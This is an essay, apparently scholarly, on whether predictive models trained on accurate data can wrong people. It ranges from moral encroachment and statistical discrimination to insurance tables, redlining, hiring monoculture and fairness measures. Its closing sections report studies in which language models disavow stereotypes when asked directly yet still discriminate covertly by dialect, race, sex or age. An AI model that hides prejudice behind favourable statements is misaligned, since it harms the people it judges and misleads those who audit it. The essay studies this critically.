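Some philosophers think that a wrong can occur before anyone makes a decision. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu considers the belief that a diner is a bad tipper, held because of the diner's race. She argues that this belief can wrong the diner even if the statistics support it and the diner does tip badly. The belief need not be false, misleading or badly reasoned, which are the usual objections. Basu points out that racist attitudes and institutions have shaped the world from which the evidence comes. An essay in The Philosopher cites Jessie Munton's similar warning that unjust structures have "gerrymandered" the evidence people encounter.

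The evidence then seems to require a belief that morality forbids. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that this conflict is real and that we cannot always escape it. Supporters of moral encroachment try to remove the conflict by arguing that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, holds that these considerations can include the risk of wronging someone by what we believe about them.

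A related idea is less controversial. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) discuss a well-known example of a traveller in Boston waiting for a train to Providence. In the usual telling, a stranger's word about where the train stops is good enough for someone with time to spare, but not for someone who would lose a job by missing the stop. They propose instead that evidence sometimes permits more than one response, such as believing a claim or withholding judgement, and that practical and moral considerations can then favour one of them.

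The opposing view is evidentialism, which Basu (2021) describes as the view that what someone ought to believe depends on the evidence. An evidentialist can say that a waiter wrongs the diner by giving him worse service, but not by expecting a small tip. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that we wrong people merely by what we believe. They compare a bad belief to a logical fallacy, which breaks a rule of reasoning but usually doesn't mean we owe anyone an apology. *Regrettable beliefs* takes a position in between, holding that even a perfectly rational believer should keep the belief but owes a substantial form of regret for it, much as a careful driver who injures a child through no fault of his own will feel more than a bystander's sorrow.

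Evidentialists have the simpler account of predictors. A model's output is typically a probability, and Enoch and Spectre note that the most plausible form of moral encroachment concerns outright belief. A loan officer could accept that an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying without concluding that the applicant will not repay. Under moral encroachment, that conclusion might be unjustified, but the bank can refuse the loan without it, because 40% is below its threshold. Refusing the loan is an action, which evidentialists can criticise on moral grounds like any other.

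Moral encroachment applies more directly to people who learn from a model's output. A manager who concludes from a model's predictions that a particular woman is not leadership material has formed the kind of belief Basu has in mind. But the fifth premise holds even if Basu's view is false, as long as people can wrong one another, or damage their society, by how they use an accurate prediction.

### The case for using accurate predictions

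Accurate predictions can save lives and money. A hospital that knows which patients are likely to become seriously ill can treat them earlier, and a court that knows which defendants are dangerous can release the others. Hellman herself cites a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which concluded that machine predictions improved on judges' decisions and reduced racial disparities. As Mayson argued, judges who rely on hunches also project past inequality into the future, so refusing to use a model may leave a society with more crime and more prejudice.

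Hellman and Eidelson can both accept this. Large benefits can outweigh the reason her principle gives, and his objection becomes an argument for the model if the model reduces racial disparities. The rule about the Sidotis' daughter is less flexible. If other people's prejudice would have hurt the girl badly, the ruling left her exposed to that harm so that prejudice would not decide where she lived. That may be right for courts, whose decisions carry the state's authority, but the harm to her still counts against it.

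Someone can also object to one use of a prediction without rejecting the others. People who know that Amy is in danger could use that knowledge to charge her more for insurance or to help keep her safe. Neither Hellman's principle nor Eidelson's gives anyone a reason to ignore her danger when offering help.

A harder objection is that somebody has to pay when a firm ignores accurate information. The Department in Los Angeles had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. Assuming men and women earned the same on average, switching to equal contributions while raising the same total would have increased men's contributions by about 2.5% and reduced women's by about 11%. Burger called this discrimination in favour of women at men's expense. Stevens replied that all group insurance contains such subsidies. Healthy workers help pay for the sick, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions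 of the married. He added that men might recover some of the money through benefits for their widows.

That reply works best when many people share a small burden and cannot easily leave. The Department's employees would have had to quit their jobs to leave its pension plan. Customers who buy their own insurance can buy less of it, which raises the price for those who remain, even if the law binds every insurer. The reply is weaker still when the burden falls on a few people. If a court releases a dangerous prisoner because his dangerousness comes from childhood abuse, his next victim suffers most of the harm. Hellman's principle allows the court to keep him in prison, but it provides no general way to decide how much others should bear to avoid compounding an injustice.

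Someone concerned about the worst off might even prefer the accurate test. Eidelson observes that an employer could select the most productive applicants and spend the savings on people in greater need, who are often not close to qualifying for the job anyway. The general duty to avoid burdening people who are already badly off gives no reason to reject this arrangement, but patterned inequality does, because cash payments would leave the same groups in the same jobs, with the stereotypes and missing contacts that result.

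Defenders of accurate prediction can also object that calling a widely accepted view a "prejudice" assumes what the argument is meant to prove. In Florida in 1981, the counsellor described disapproval of the mother's new relationship as the view of society, but the Supreme Court later described it as bias. A survey of Floridians could not have settled which description was right.

Basu, Hellman and Eidelson differ in how much they assume. Basu starts from beliefs that she classes as racist, so her argument is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects that description. Hellman has to identify an earlier injustice, but she can often find one that her opponents recognise. An insurer that wants to charge Amy more can still agree that her partner was wrong to hit her. Eidelson assumes the least, because he does not need to call anyone's opinion a prejudice. He claims that inequality along racial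 or gender lines makes many people's lives worse, which opponents can dispute with evidence.

These accounts don't cover every norm. A preference for assertive managers may not result from injustice or follow racial or gender lines. Critics then have to argue against the norm itself, for example by showing that quiet managers do equally good work, or by arguing, as Mill did, that people should be free to differ. Defenders also have to argue for the norm, since a model's accurate predictions don't justify it.

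## How bias learned from accurate data differs from older social bias

Societies preserved their prejudices for centuries before anyone could train a model, and the pension dispute in Los Angeles concerned mortality tables rather than a trained model. Whether a predictor adds anything new depends on whether we compare it with a bigoted individual, a discriminatory law, an employer who judges people by group averages, or the risk classes used by insurers and mortgage lenders.

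### Dislike, law and averages

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated personal prejudice as a taste that an employer pays for. An employer who refuses to hire Black workers misses some good ones, and a competitor without that prejudice can hire them and make more money. Competition should therefore reduce the practice, although it lasted for generations in the American South, where law and custom supported it.

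People can apply a discriminatory law without disliking anyone. A Louisiana law of 1890 made railways carry Black and white passengers in separate carriages, and conductors had to enforce it whatever they thought. Such a law covers everyone in its territory, but its text is public, so opponents know what to challenge. Homer Plessy's supporters arranged his arrest to test the Louisiana law, with help from a railway that disliked paying for extra carriages. They lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1896.

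Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) described an employer who has no dislike of any group and wants only good workers. This is statistical discrimination. In Phelps's version, an applicant's test score is their true ability plus some random error, and the employer's best estimate of their ability is

γ × (test score) + (1 − γ) × (group average)

Here γ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two groups average 60 and 50. If one applicant from each group scores 70, their estimated abilities are 65 and 60, and an employer with one vacancy hires the applicant from the first group.

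Phelps also considered groups with equal averages where the test is less reliable for one of them. If both averages are 60 and γ is 0.5 for one group and 0.25 for the other, applicants who score 80 get estimates of 70 and 65, while applicants who score 40 get 50 and 55. The less reliable test hurts the most able members of the second group and helps the least able. Arrow argued that differences in group averages can come from employers' beliefs about the groups, which become self-fulfilling. Coate and Loury later built their model on this idea.

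If abilities and errors follow bell curves, a predictor that minimises squared error will learn Phelps's formula from any data that reveal a person's group. It then automates what a careful employer would do by hand. Competition, which Becker expected to reduce discrimination, gives no protection here because the employer profits from the accuracy. A predictor trained on managers' opinions is closer to the prejudiced employer Becker described. It copies a taste for discrimination that makes the firm lose good workers, and the firm will never notice the loss if it tests the model only by its agreement with the managers.

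### Insurance tables and mortgage maps

American life insurers used statistics to justify racial prejudice well before computers existed. In 1881 the Prudential cut the benefits on Black customers' policies by a third without cutting their premiums, citing their higher death rate. A trade publication defended race-based rates in 1891 by saying that "there is no sentiment and there are no politics in it". The Living Library's *How Insurance Companies Used Bad Science to Discriminate* reports that the public largely accepted the insurers' statistical explanation, and that companies assigned the same risk to all Black Americans, regardless of their health.

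The Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, gave the fullest defence in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Book Review* of a recent history, he collected disease rates from the National Board of Health, arrest and imprisonment figures from Philadelphia and New Jersey, and financial records from Georgia and Virginia. He wrote in his preface that he was free of personal bias on the subject because he was German by birth. He concluded from what he called "the plain language of the facts", as Bunk quotes him, that Black Americans had been better off enslaved, and he expected them to die out. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a note for doctors, repeated his figures, including a tuberculosis death rate nearly four times as high among Black adults as among white adults. It also repeated his opinion that equal insurance rates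 would be "the height of folly".

The mathematician Kelly Miller replied within a year in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897). He called the book the most thorough statistical treatment of its subject so far, but criticised the census figures it relied on and its neglect of living conditions. Hoffman's main observation, that Black Americans died younger, was roughly right. But he made the mistake Haslanger describes by attributing to race a pattern that poverty and segregation could explain. The population he expected to disappear has grown from about 7.5 million in 1890 to more than 40 million.

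Mortgage lending followed a similar course. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, had local estate agents and lenders grade neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A to D, with D coloured red on its maps. Its forms included questions about Black and foreign-born residents, and Black neighbourhoods nearly always got a D. Many appraisers believed that house prices fell when Black families moved in. They were right where white buyers left and banks refused to lend, and low grades could help to keep prices down in those places.

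Historians disagree about how much effect the maps themselves had. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder (2021) found that home ownership and house values were lower for decades on the worse-graded side of the boundaries. Price Fishback and colleagues found that the agency had made most of its loans before it drew the maps, and attributed a larger role to the Federal Housing Administration, a separate body that insured mortgages across the country. Its manual was a national scoring model on paper. It had appraisers score each location on a grid of weighted points, and told them to treat the arrival of "inharmonious" racial groups as a risk.

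### What a predictor changes

Bias learned from accurate data differs from older social bias only in degree, and not by much. One proposed difference is that a predictor can discriminate even when nobody involved is prejudiced. This distinguishes it from the bigot, but not from the railway conductor or Phelps's employer. A model can also preserve a prejudice after the people who supplied its labels have changed their minds, as can an old rate table or a law that nobody repeals.

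A predictor's apparent impartiality is also a matter of degree. Hoffman claimed to have no bias, and Wu and Zhang claimed much the same for their face classifier. The experiments that found less outrage at discrimination by algorithms compared an algorithm with a person. To show that computing adds authority of its own, researchers would have to compare people's reactions to a model's score with their reactions to the same score from a printed table.

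Another complaint is that the person affected has no one to argue with. In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) holds that opacity, efficiency and minimal human intervention distinguish algorithms from older institutions, because even an obscure bureaucracy is always run by people. Those people could often do little to help, however. A Prudential agent could not change the company's rates, just as a recruiter cannot change a vendor's model. But Miller could argue with Hoffman in public because Hoffman had published his figures and reasoning, whereas firms that sell predictors usually keep both secret. Firms could reverse much of this loss by publishing their methods and appointing someone to hear appeals.

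Such appeals would still be necessary even if predictions were accurate. *When Machine Learning is Facially Invalid*, a column for computer scientists, argues that a system that identifies criminals by their faces would conflict with the rule of law even if it were always right. Police should give a suspect a plausible explanation for their suspicion, and a correlation between face shape and criminality does not provide one.

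The most plausible difference in kind is that a predictor can apply patterns that nobody has named. Hoffman's tables used race and the mortgage maps used neighbourhoods, so people knew which group the rule put them in. By contrast, the company pymetrics screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics built a model for each client by recording how at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role played the games, then training a classifier to distinguish them from random people in its database. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays like the current staff. Applicants who play differently have no name as a group and no way to find one another, so they can't campaign or bring a discrimination case together.

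The credit scores lenders used in the late 1950s are a partial precedent, because their weights also came from statistics. But those scores rested on a short list of items, such as income and time at an address, so a refused borrower could at least guess which ones mattered. The law can bring back this situation by limiting what a model may use, which leaves little data in which it could find unnamed patterns. *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* notes that the American Affordable Care Act lets insurers consider only five factors when setting health premiums, including age, location and tobacco use.

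### One model for many employers

Critics worry most about one model serving many institutions. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), begin with a single employer who has a silly rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this wrongs nobody, because employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. (Rejecting people for their race is wrong for other reasons.)

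Trained models also learn arbitrary rules. If the few graduates of some college in the training data happened to be bad employees, the model may mark down everyone who went there. Those graduates lose one chance of a job if a single firm uses the model, but most of their chances if most firms use it or use separate models trained on the same data. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale does enough harm to need a justification. A rule that doesn't help the employer has no justification, and even one that helps may not be justified. They propose that firms choose at random among models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes, so that the same mistake doesn't count against the same person everywhere.

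Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same screen, the chance is 50%.

Real employers will usually fall somewhere between. Suppose employer *i* gives an applicant the score *S* + *E*ᵢ, where *S* is the same for all ten employers and *E*ᵢ is specific to employer *i*, and rejects anyone who scores below zero. Suppose also that *S* and the ten *E*ᵢ are independent and have the same distribution, symmetric around zero. Then all ten employers reject an applicant when −*S* is larger than every *E*ᵢ. Since −*S* and the ten *E*ᵢ are each equally likely to be the largest of the eleven numbers, this happens to 1 applicant in 11.

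| How the ten employers decide | Applicants with no offer | Applicants with ten offers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Scores half shared, half their own | 9% | 9% |
| One identical screen | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who looked at one employer at a time would see no difference between the rows, since each employer always rejects half. But the top row does not represent hiring before computers, because employers may already have shared a prejudice, which would have been part of *S*.

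Bommasani and colleagues measured how far real outcomes depart from independence, using about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models rejected 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% failed all four screens, and of those who applied for ten, 4% failed all ten. If every decision had been independent with a 42% chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The excess was still clear after the researchers allowed for differences in rejection rates between positions. When they simulated people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every screen below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independence.

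The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if firms decided independently. This suggests that a shared vendor makes hiring more uniform, but the economists designed their fictional applicants to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and human recruiters who noticed the differences would often agree with one another.

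Firms that choose different language models may still make similar decisions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently.

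Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten newer models choose between pairs of invented candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the other one. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% after pretraining to 17.3% after further training. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But the further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates, and the final exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates, whereas human employers in the experiment with 108 firms had on average favoured white candidates, to a degree that varied widely between firms. The bias that language models spread through a labour market may therefore differ from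 the bias that was already there.

Models' errors are also correlated outside hiring. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this equivalent number is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, here about 0.68.

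These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who said "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events surprised them both. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of test data that Kim and colleagues used and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, this method will treat the questions it affects as hard and miss what the models have in common.

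Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. In the example with one identical screen, half the applicants hold ten offers each but can accept only one, so employers with empty posts would have to make offers to lower-ranked applicants. The 50% therefore measures how many people fail the screen, not how many stay unemployed. A firm with a fixed pass mark might leave a post empty instead, but Hedden and Raghavan see no evidence that sharing an algorithm raises unemployment. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because they had more offers to choose from.

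The objection is right about totals, but it matters who the ten people are. With a shared ranking, the same ten will be at the bottom again the next time they apply, while different rankings would spread the rejections across more people. Employers can also lose. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's (2021) result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave everyone worse off. A firm that hires second with the same ranking learns nothing new about the candidates its rival passed over, so it repeats any mistake the rival made.

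When a whole society holds a prejudice, it matters less whether everyone uses the same model. If ten vendors each train a model on accurate records of that prejudice, all ten models will be prejudiced, so breaking up a monopoly would not help. A shared model does more damage when it spreads a local prejudice, such as one firm's dislike of quiet managers, everywhere. Even then, it differs from older social bias only in degree, since segregation laws covered whole states and the Federal Housing Administration's scoring grid covered the whole country.

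### Whether algorithms are easier to correct

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), argue that discrimination is often easier to investigate in an algorithm than in a human decision. When a manager turns down a woman, a court has to work out why from a handful of ambiguous decisions and the manager's own account, and the manager may be lying or may not know the reason. With an algorithm, investigators can look up which outcome its designers chose for it to predict and which facts it could use. They can also run it again with one detail changed, or retrain it on a different outcome to see how much of the gap between groups came from the designers' choice of outcome.

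Unlike a human manager, a selection program can be rerun to test its decisions. Collier exposed the St George's program by changing two entries on a form. Medical schools that had worse records but used human selectors could not be tested this way. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale when they put about 940 applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, a result that no study of human recruiters could have established.

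The case made by Kleinberg and his co-authors depends on suitable regulation, and in particular on access to the data, a stated objective, and someone with the power to change the model. The pymetrics study shows why access matters. American regulators usually look more closely when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's. The company's researchers had pooled all applications and found no such gap. In the pooled data, the models passed 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But firms hire for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The researchers could do this analysis only because pymetrics had agreed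 to hand over its records. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but employers have discretion over whether they count as covered, and the official guidance does not address the difference between pooled results and results for each position.

A stated objective helps if investigators can compare it with a better measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the cost of patients' care with how ill the patients were. It helps less when the objective is to predict an opinion, such as which hairstyles look professional, because a prediction that matches a prejudiced opinion counts as correct. Most audits compare named groups, so they would miss people whom a model rejects for not playing games the way current staff do.

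It can be hard to tell who has the power to change a model. The employer chooses which employees serve as examples, the vendor trains the model, and neither may feel responsible for the result. Pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model it built, but some positions still failed the test. A shared model is an advantage when someone can change it. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, and one correction would reach every firm that uses it.

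Correcting a formula does not always end discrimination. The Prudential's explicit insurance rates made the unequal treatment easy to prove, and Massachusetts banned race-based rates in 1884, followed by other states. Insurers responded by telling their agents not to seek Black customers and by refusing to pay commission on policies sold to them. An employer required to use a corrected model could likewise change where it advertises its jobs, and the model's records would not include the people who never applied.

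## Whether to correct the model, and by what standard

Before a regulator can require employers to use a corrected model, somebody has to decide what the model should output instead. Better data will show what that is if the original data left out a group or came from a faulty instrument. But when the data accurately record prejudice, adding more will only make the model match that prejudice more closely, so the standard for correcting it has to come from something other than the data.

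England had to choose such a standard quickly in August 2020. The pandemic had stopped school-leavers from sitting A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades to match each school's past results. According to *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, grades rose at small private schools and fell at larger state schools, and earlier students' results limited the grades a strong student at a weak school could get. Poorer and ethnic minority students lost the most, yet the algorithm was well designed if its purpose was to reproduce historical trends.

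After a public outcry, students got the grades their teachers had predicted. But teachers were generous, and the share of grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. The switch also did not address why some schools had poor results.

### Two assumptions about what lies behind the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why data alone cannot show what a fair model would do. They distinguish the qualities we would like to base a decision on from the features we can record. For example, a university may want students with perseverance, but it sees only their answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. They define a fair procedure as one that gives similar decisions to people who are similar in the qualities that matter. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so anyone who claims a procedure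 is fair has to assume something about them.

One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get": the recorded features match the real qualities closely. In that case, a university that treats applicants with similar records similarly will also treat similar people similarly. (Even then, a yes-or-no decision will separate some applicants who are almost identical but fall on either side of the line.)

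The other assumption, "we're all equal," is that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a large gap in the records must come from how society treats the groups or how they are measured. Friedler and colleagues prove that if this is true, giving the groups equal outcomes guarantees a decision that does not distort one group relative to another. But if one group really is better at the task, equal outcomes discriminate against that group, because its members get worse decisions than less able people in the other.

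Often no one can check which assumption is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend at the same rate, although the police arrest one group more often for the same crime. Longer sentences for that group would be hard to justify, but a court with only the arrest figures cannot tell this situation from one in which the groups reoffend at different rates.

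Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal". Someone may accept that the groups differ but think a decision should ignore the difference, because it comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same, but accurate data cannot refute a moral claim. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who thought people disagree about this partly because they disagree about when in life opportunities should be equal. A university that selects on ability at eighteen and one that tries to select on potential at birth could use the same exam results and want different corrections.

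When the label is an opinion, such as how professional a hairstyle looks, only the moral reading applies, because the label doesn't measure a hidden quality that the groups could share equally. A developer who wants a model to rate braids and straight hair alike has to defend the change on moral grounds, rather than as a correction to a measurement.

### Measures that give opposite verdicts

Developers usually judge whether a model is fair with a numerical measure. Wachter and colleagues call a measure bias-preserving if a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would always pass it, and bias-transforming if such a model might fail.

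Suppose a firm's managers considered 100 men and 100 women for promotion and chose 60 of the men and 40 of the women. One model copies every decision. A developer has adjusted a second model to choose 50 of each, by dropping ten men the managers promoted and adding ten women they passed over.

| | Exact copy: men | Exact copy: women | Adjusted model: men | Adjusted model: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
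| Share the model promotes | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Share promoted among people the managers promoted | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Share promoted among people the managers passed over | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Demographic parity, a bias-transforming measure, compares the top row across the groups. The exact copy fails it and the adjusted model passes. Equalised odds, a bias-preserving measure, compares the other two rows, and the results are reversed. If the managers judged well, the adjusted model denies ten men promotions they had earned. If the managers held women to a higher standard, it corrects ten of their mistakes, but equalised odds counts each of those ten promotions as an error.

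Wachter and colleagues classified 20 measures from a 2018 review and found that 13 were bias-preserving, two of them only where a model can predict perfectly without using race or sex. Well-known theorems prove that several popular measures cannot all hold at once unless the predictor is perfect. Wachter and colleagues infer that choosing between two bias-preserving measures means choosing how to distribute a model's mistakes, without questioning the labels.

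Bias-preserving measures are also hard to check once a model is in use. A bank cannot calculate its error rates for the people it refused unless it lends to some of them. Demographic parity can be checked from the decisions alone. But a bank that enforced it blindly might lend to people who earn too little to repay, and the resulting bankruptcies could make the disadvantaged group worse off.

A compromise is to require equal rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as those with similar salaries. Wachter and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). Someone must decide what is relevant, and a bank that compares only people with equal salaries ignores any discrimination that helped set those salaries. Wachter and colleagues admit that a developer could pick whichever basis for comparison makes the model look best, and they want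 developers to publish their choice so that others can dispute it. They also acknowledge that their argument assumes existing inequality is wrong, and that someone who sees nothing wrong with it has no reason to object to a model that preserves it.

A firm could satisfy any of these measures for women and men and still reject quiet people of both sexes. Similarly, Social Norm Bias persisted under the fairness methods that Cheng and colleagues tested.

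### What each correction costs

A developer who has chosen a standard can apply it in several ways. One is to change the label, which works when a better record exists, as it did in Obermeyer and colleagues' health study. Better labels tend to be expensive and slow to collect. A firm that wants to predict how well a candidate's team will perform, for example, has to wait for the team's results. The new label may also contain injustice, as loan repayment can.

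Another method keeps the label and constrains the output. Instead of minimising error alone, the developer minimises

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + λ × (gap between the groups' selection rates)

where λ is how much the developer cares about the gap. In the promotion example, each percentage point off the gap adds half a percentage point of disagreement with the managers. If λ is below one half, the best model is the exact copy. If it is above one half, the best model promotes women and men at the same rate. The firm's records contain no information about what λ should be.

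The constraint harms the people who lose a promotion because of it, and if the managers were right about merit, it also harms the firm. The simplest version may also be illegal in the United States, where federal law has forbidden employers since 1991 to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes.

A model that reports opinions can show how much they vary. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) describes a system for moderating online comments that predicts how each rater would respond. The moderator chooses the make-up of a "jury", for instance how many members should be women or Black, and the system reports the jury's verdict. The juries that moderators chose changed 14% of the decisions. This method needs many ratings from identifiable kinds of people. It makes the choice of standard visible but no easier, because the moderator still has to remove the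 comment or leave it up.

It is easier to label the output as a description of opinion, with words such as "most of our raters would call this rude". This would make the output true, but it might not weaken the norm. A warning made no detectable difference to the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. A true report of what most people do can even increase conformity. In a 2007 experiment, Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how much energy their neighbours used. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. Adding a smiling face to the low users' message, as a sign of approval, stopped the increase.

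Developers can also decide not to deploy a model. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers had made it ignore such terms but could not be sure that it would not use others in the same way. The drawback of not deploying a model is that people make the decisions instead, often the same people whose prejudices the model had learned, and nobody can rerun their decisions to find out what went wrong.

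The best option depends on what the output is for. A model that helps a newcomer understand local manners should describe them accurately, including how much they vary and which population they belong to. If a model is used to decide who gets a job, it should predict something other than approval if possible. If it can predict only approval, a firm gains little from automation beyond speed and consistency, and there is a strong case for not using the model.

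### What developers do to language models

Chatbot developers do most of their correcting after pretraining, by training the model on sample answers and raters' preferences. Several companies also write a document describing how the model should behave and have another model grade its answers against it. The raters' instructions and the document supply a standard that doesn't come from the pretraining data.

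Developers then test the result, often with questions that invite a stereotype. In one widely used test, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi with a phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Recent models do well on such questions, but a model can learn to avoid stating a prejudice and still act on it.

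Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They showed five language models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. GPT-4 chose mostly favourable adjectives when asked directly about Black people, but strongly unfavourable ones when it saw only the dialect. The models sentenced to death 27.7% of hypothetical murderers who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. Training on human ratings had made the open stereotypes more favourable but had not reduced the prejudice against the dialect.

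Those models are old, but later ones have shown a similar split. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted a test that psychologists use to detect attitudes people will not admit. They asked eight models to match words with names typical of different groups, and to choose between people for a task. The models rejected most stereotypes when asked about them directly. But they still linked Black people with weapons and women with the arts, and their choices between people reflected similar stereotypes.

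Developers seem to correct mainly the prejudices they look for. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that models rated dialect speakers as less educated. Naming the group produced more bias than showing the dialect, the reverse of the pattern for race. This is probably because nobody had trained the models to speak well of dialect speakers. Developers may also have overlooked prejudice about age, given what Bone and colleagues found about older candidates.

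Correction can also go too far. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, after users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and some showed Black or Asian soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where it shouldn't. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race and sex. With simple instructions, the models treated candidates about equally. When they added realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

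Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably close the gap. The researchers then found the directions in each model's internal numbers that tracked race and sex, and neutralised them while the model ran, which brought the gap below 2.5 points in every case. Making a model ignore race and sex is itself a choice of standard, and people who favour equal outcomes might reject it.

Treating groups alike can be a mistake too. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions where the right answer depends on the group. For example, American law requires men but not women to register for a military draft. Models that scored almost perfectly on standard bias tests did much worse on these questions, and some methods of reducing bias lowered their scores further.

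### Whose norms replace the public's

Each of these corrections replaces the pattern in the data with somebody's judgement. With chatbots, that person usually works for one of a few companies. A model that copies public opinion at least takes its answers from many people. After correction, hundreds of millions of users get answers that a small staff finds acceptable, and they cannot vote that staff out. The staff may also be wrong. In the 1950s, a company correcting a model towards educated opinion would have taught it that homosexuality was an illness. Mill feared uniform opinion whether or not it was correct, so a company's good intentions would have done little to reassure him.

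There is evidence that models do take on the outlook of their raters and developers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans, and found that training on human feedback moved the answers towards those of liberal, educated and well-off people. Correction can also leave users misinformed. Someone who asks whether interviewers will mind her braids needs to know that some will, but a model that has learned never to express the prejudice may tell her not to worry.

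The uncorrected model doesn't express the public's norms either, so part of the objection is mistaken. Its developers chose its training text, and Eriksson and colleagues found that even its picture of American manners can be wrong. Every version of the model reflects developers' choices, but some choices are more acceptable than others. A company that trains a model to report opinion accurately imposes less of its own view than one that trains it to give the company's verdict on the death penalty.

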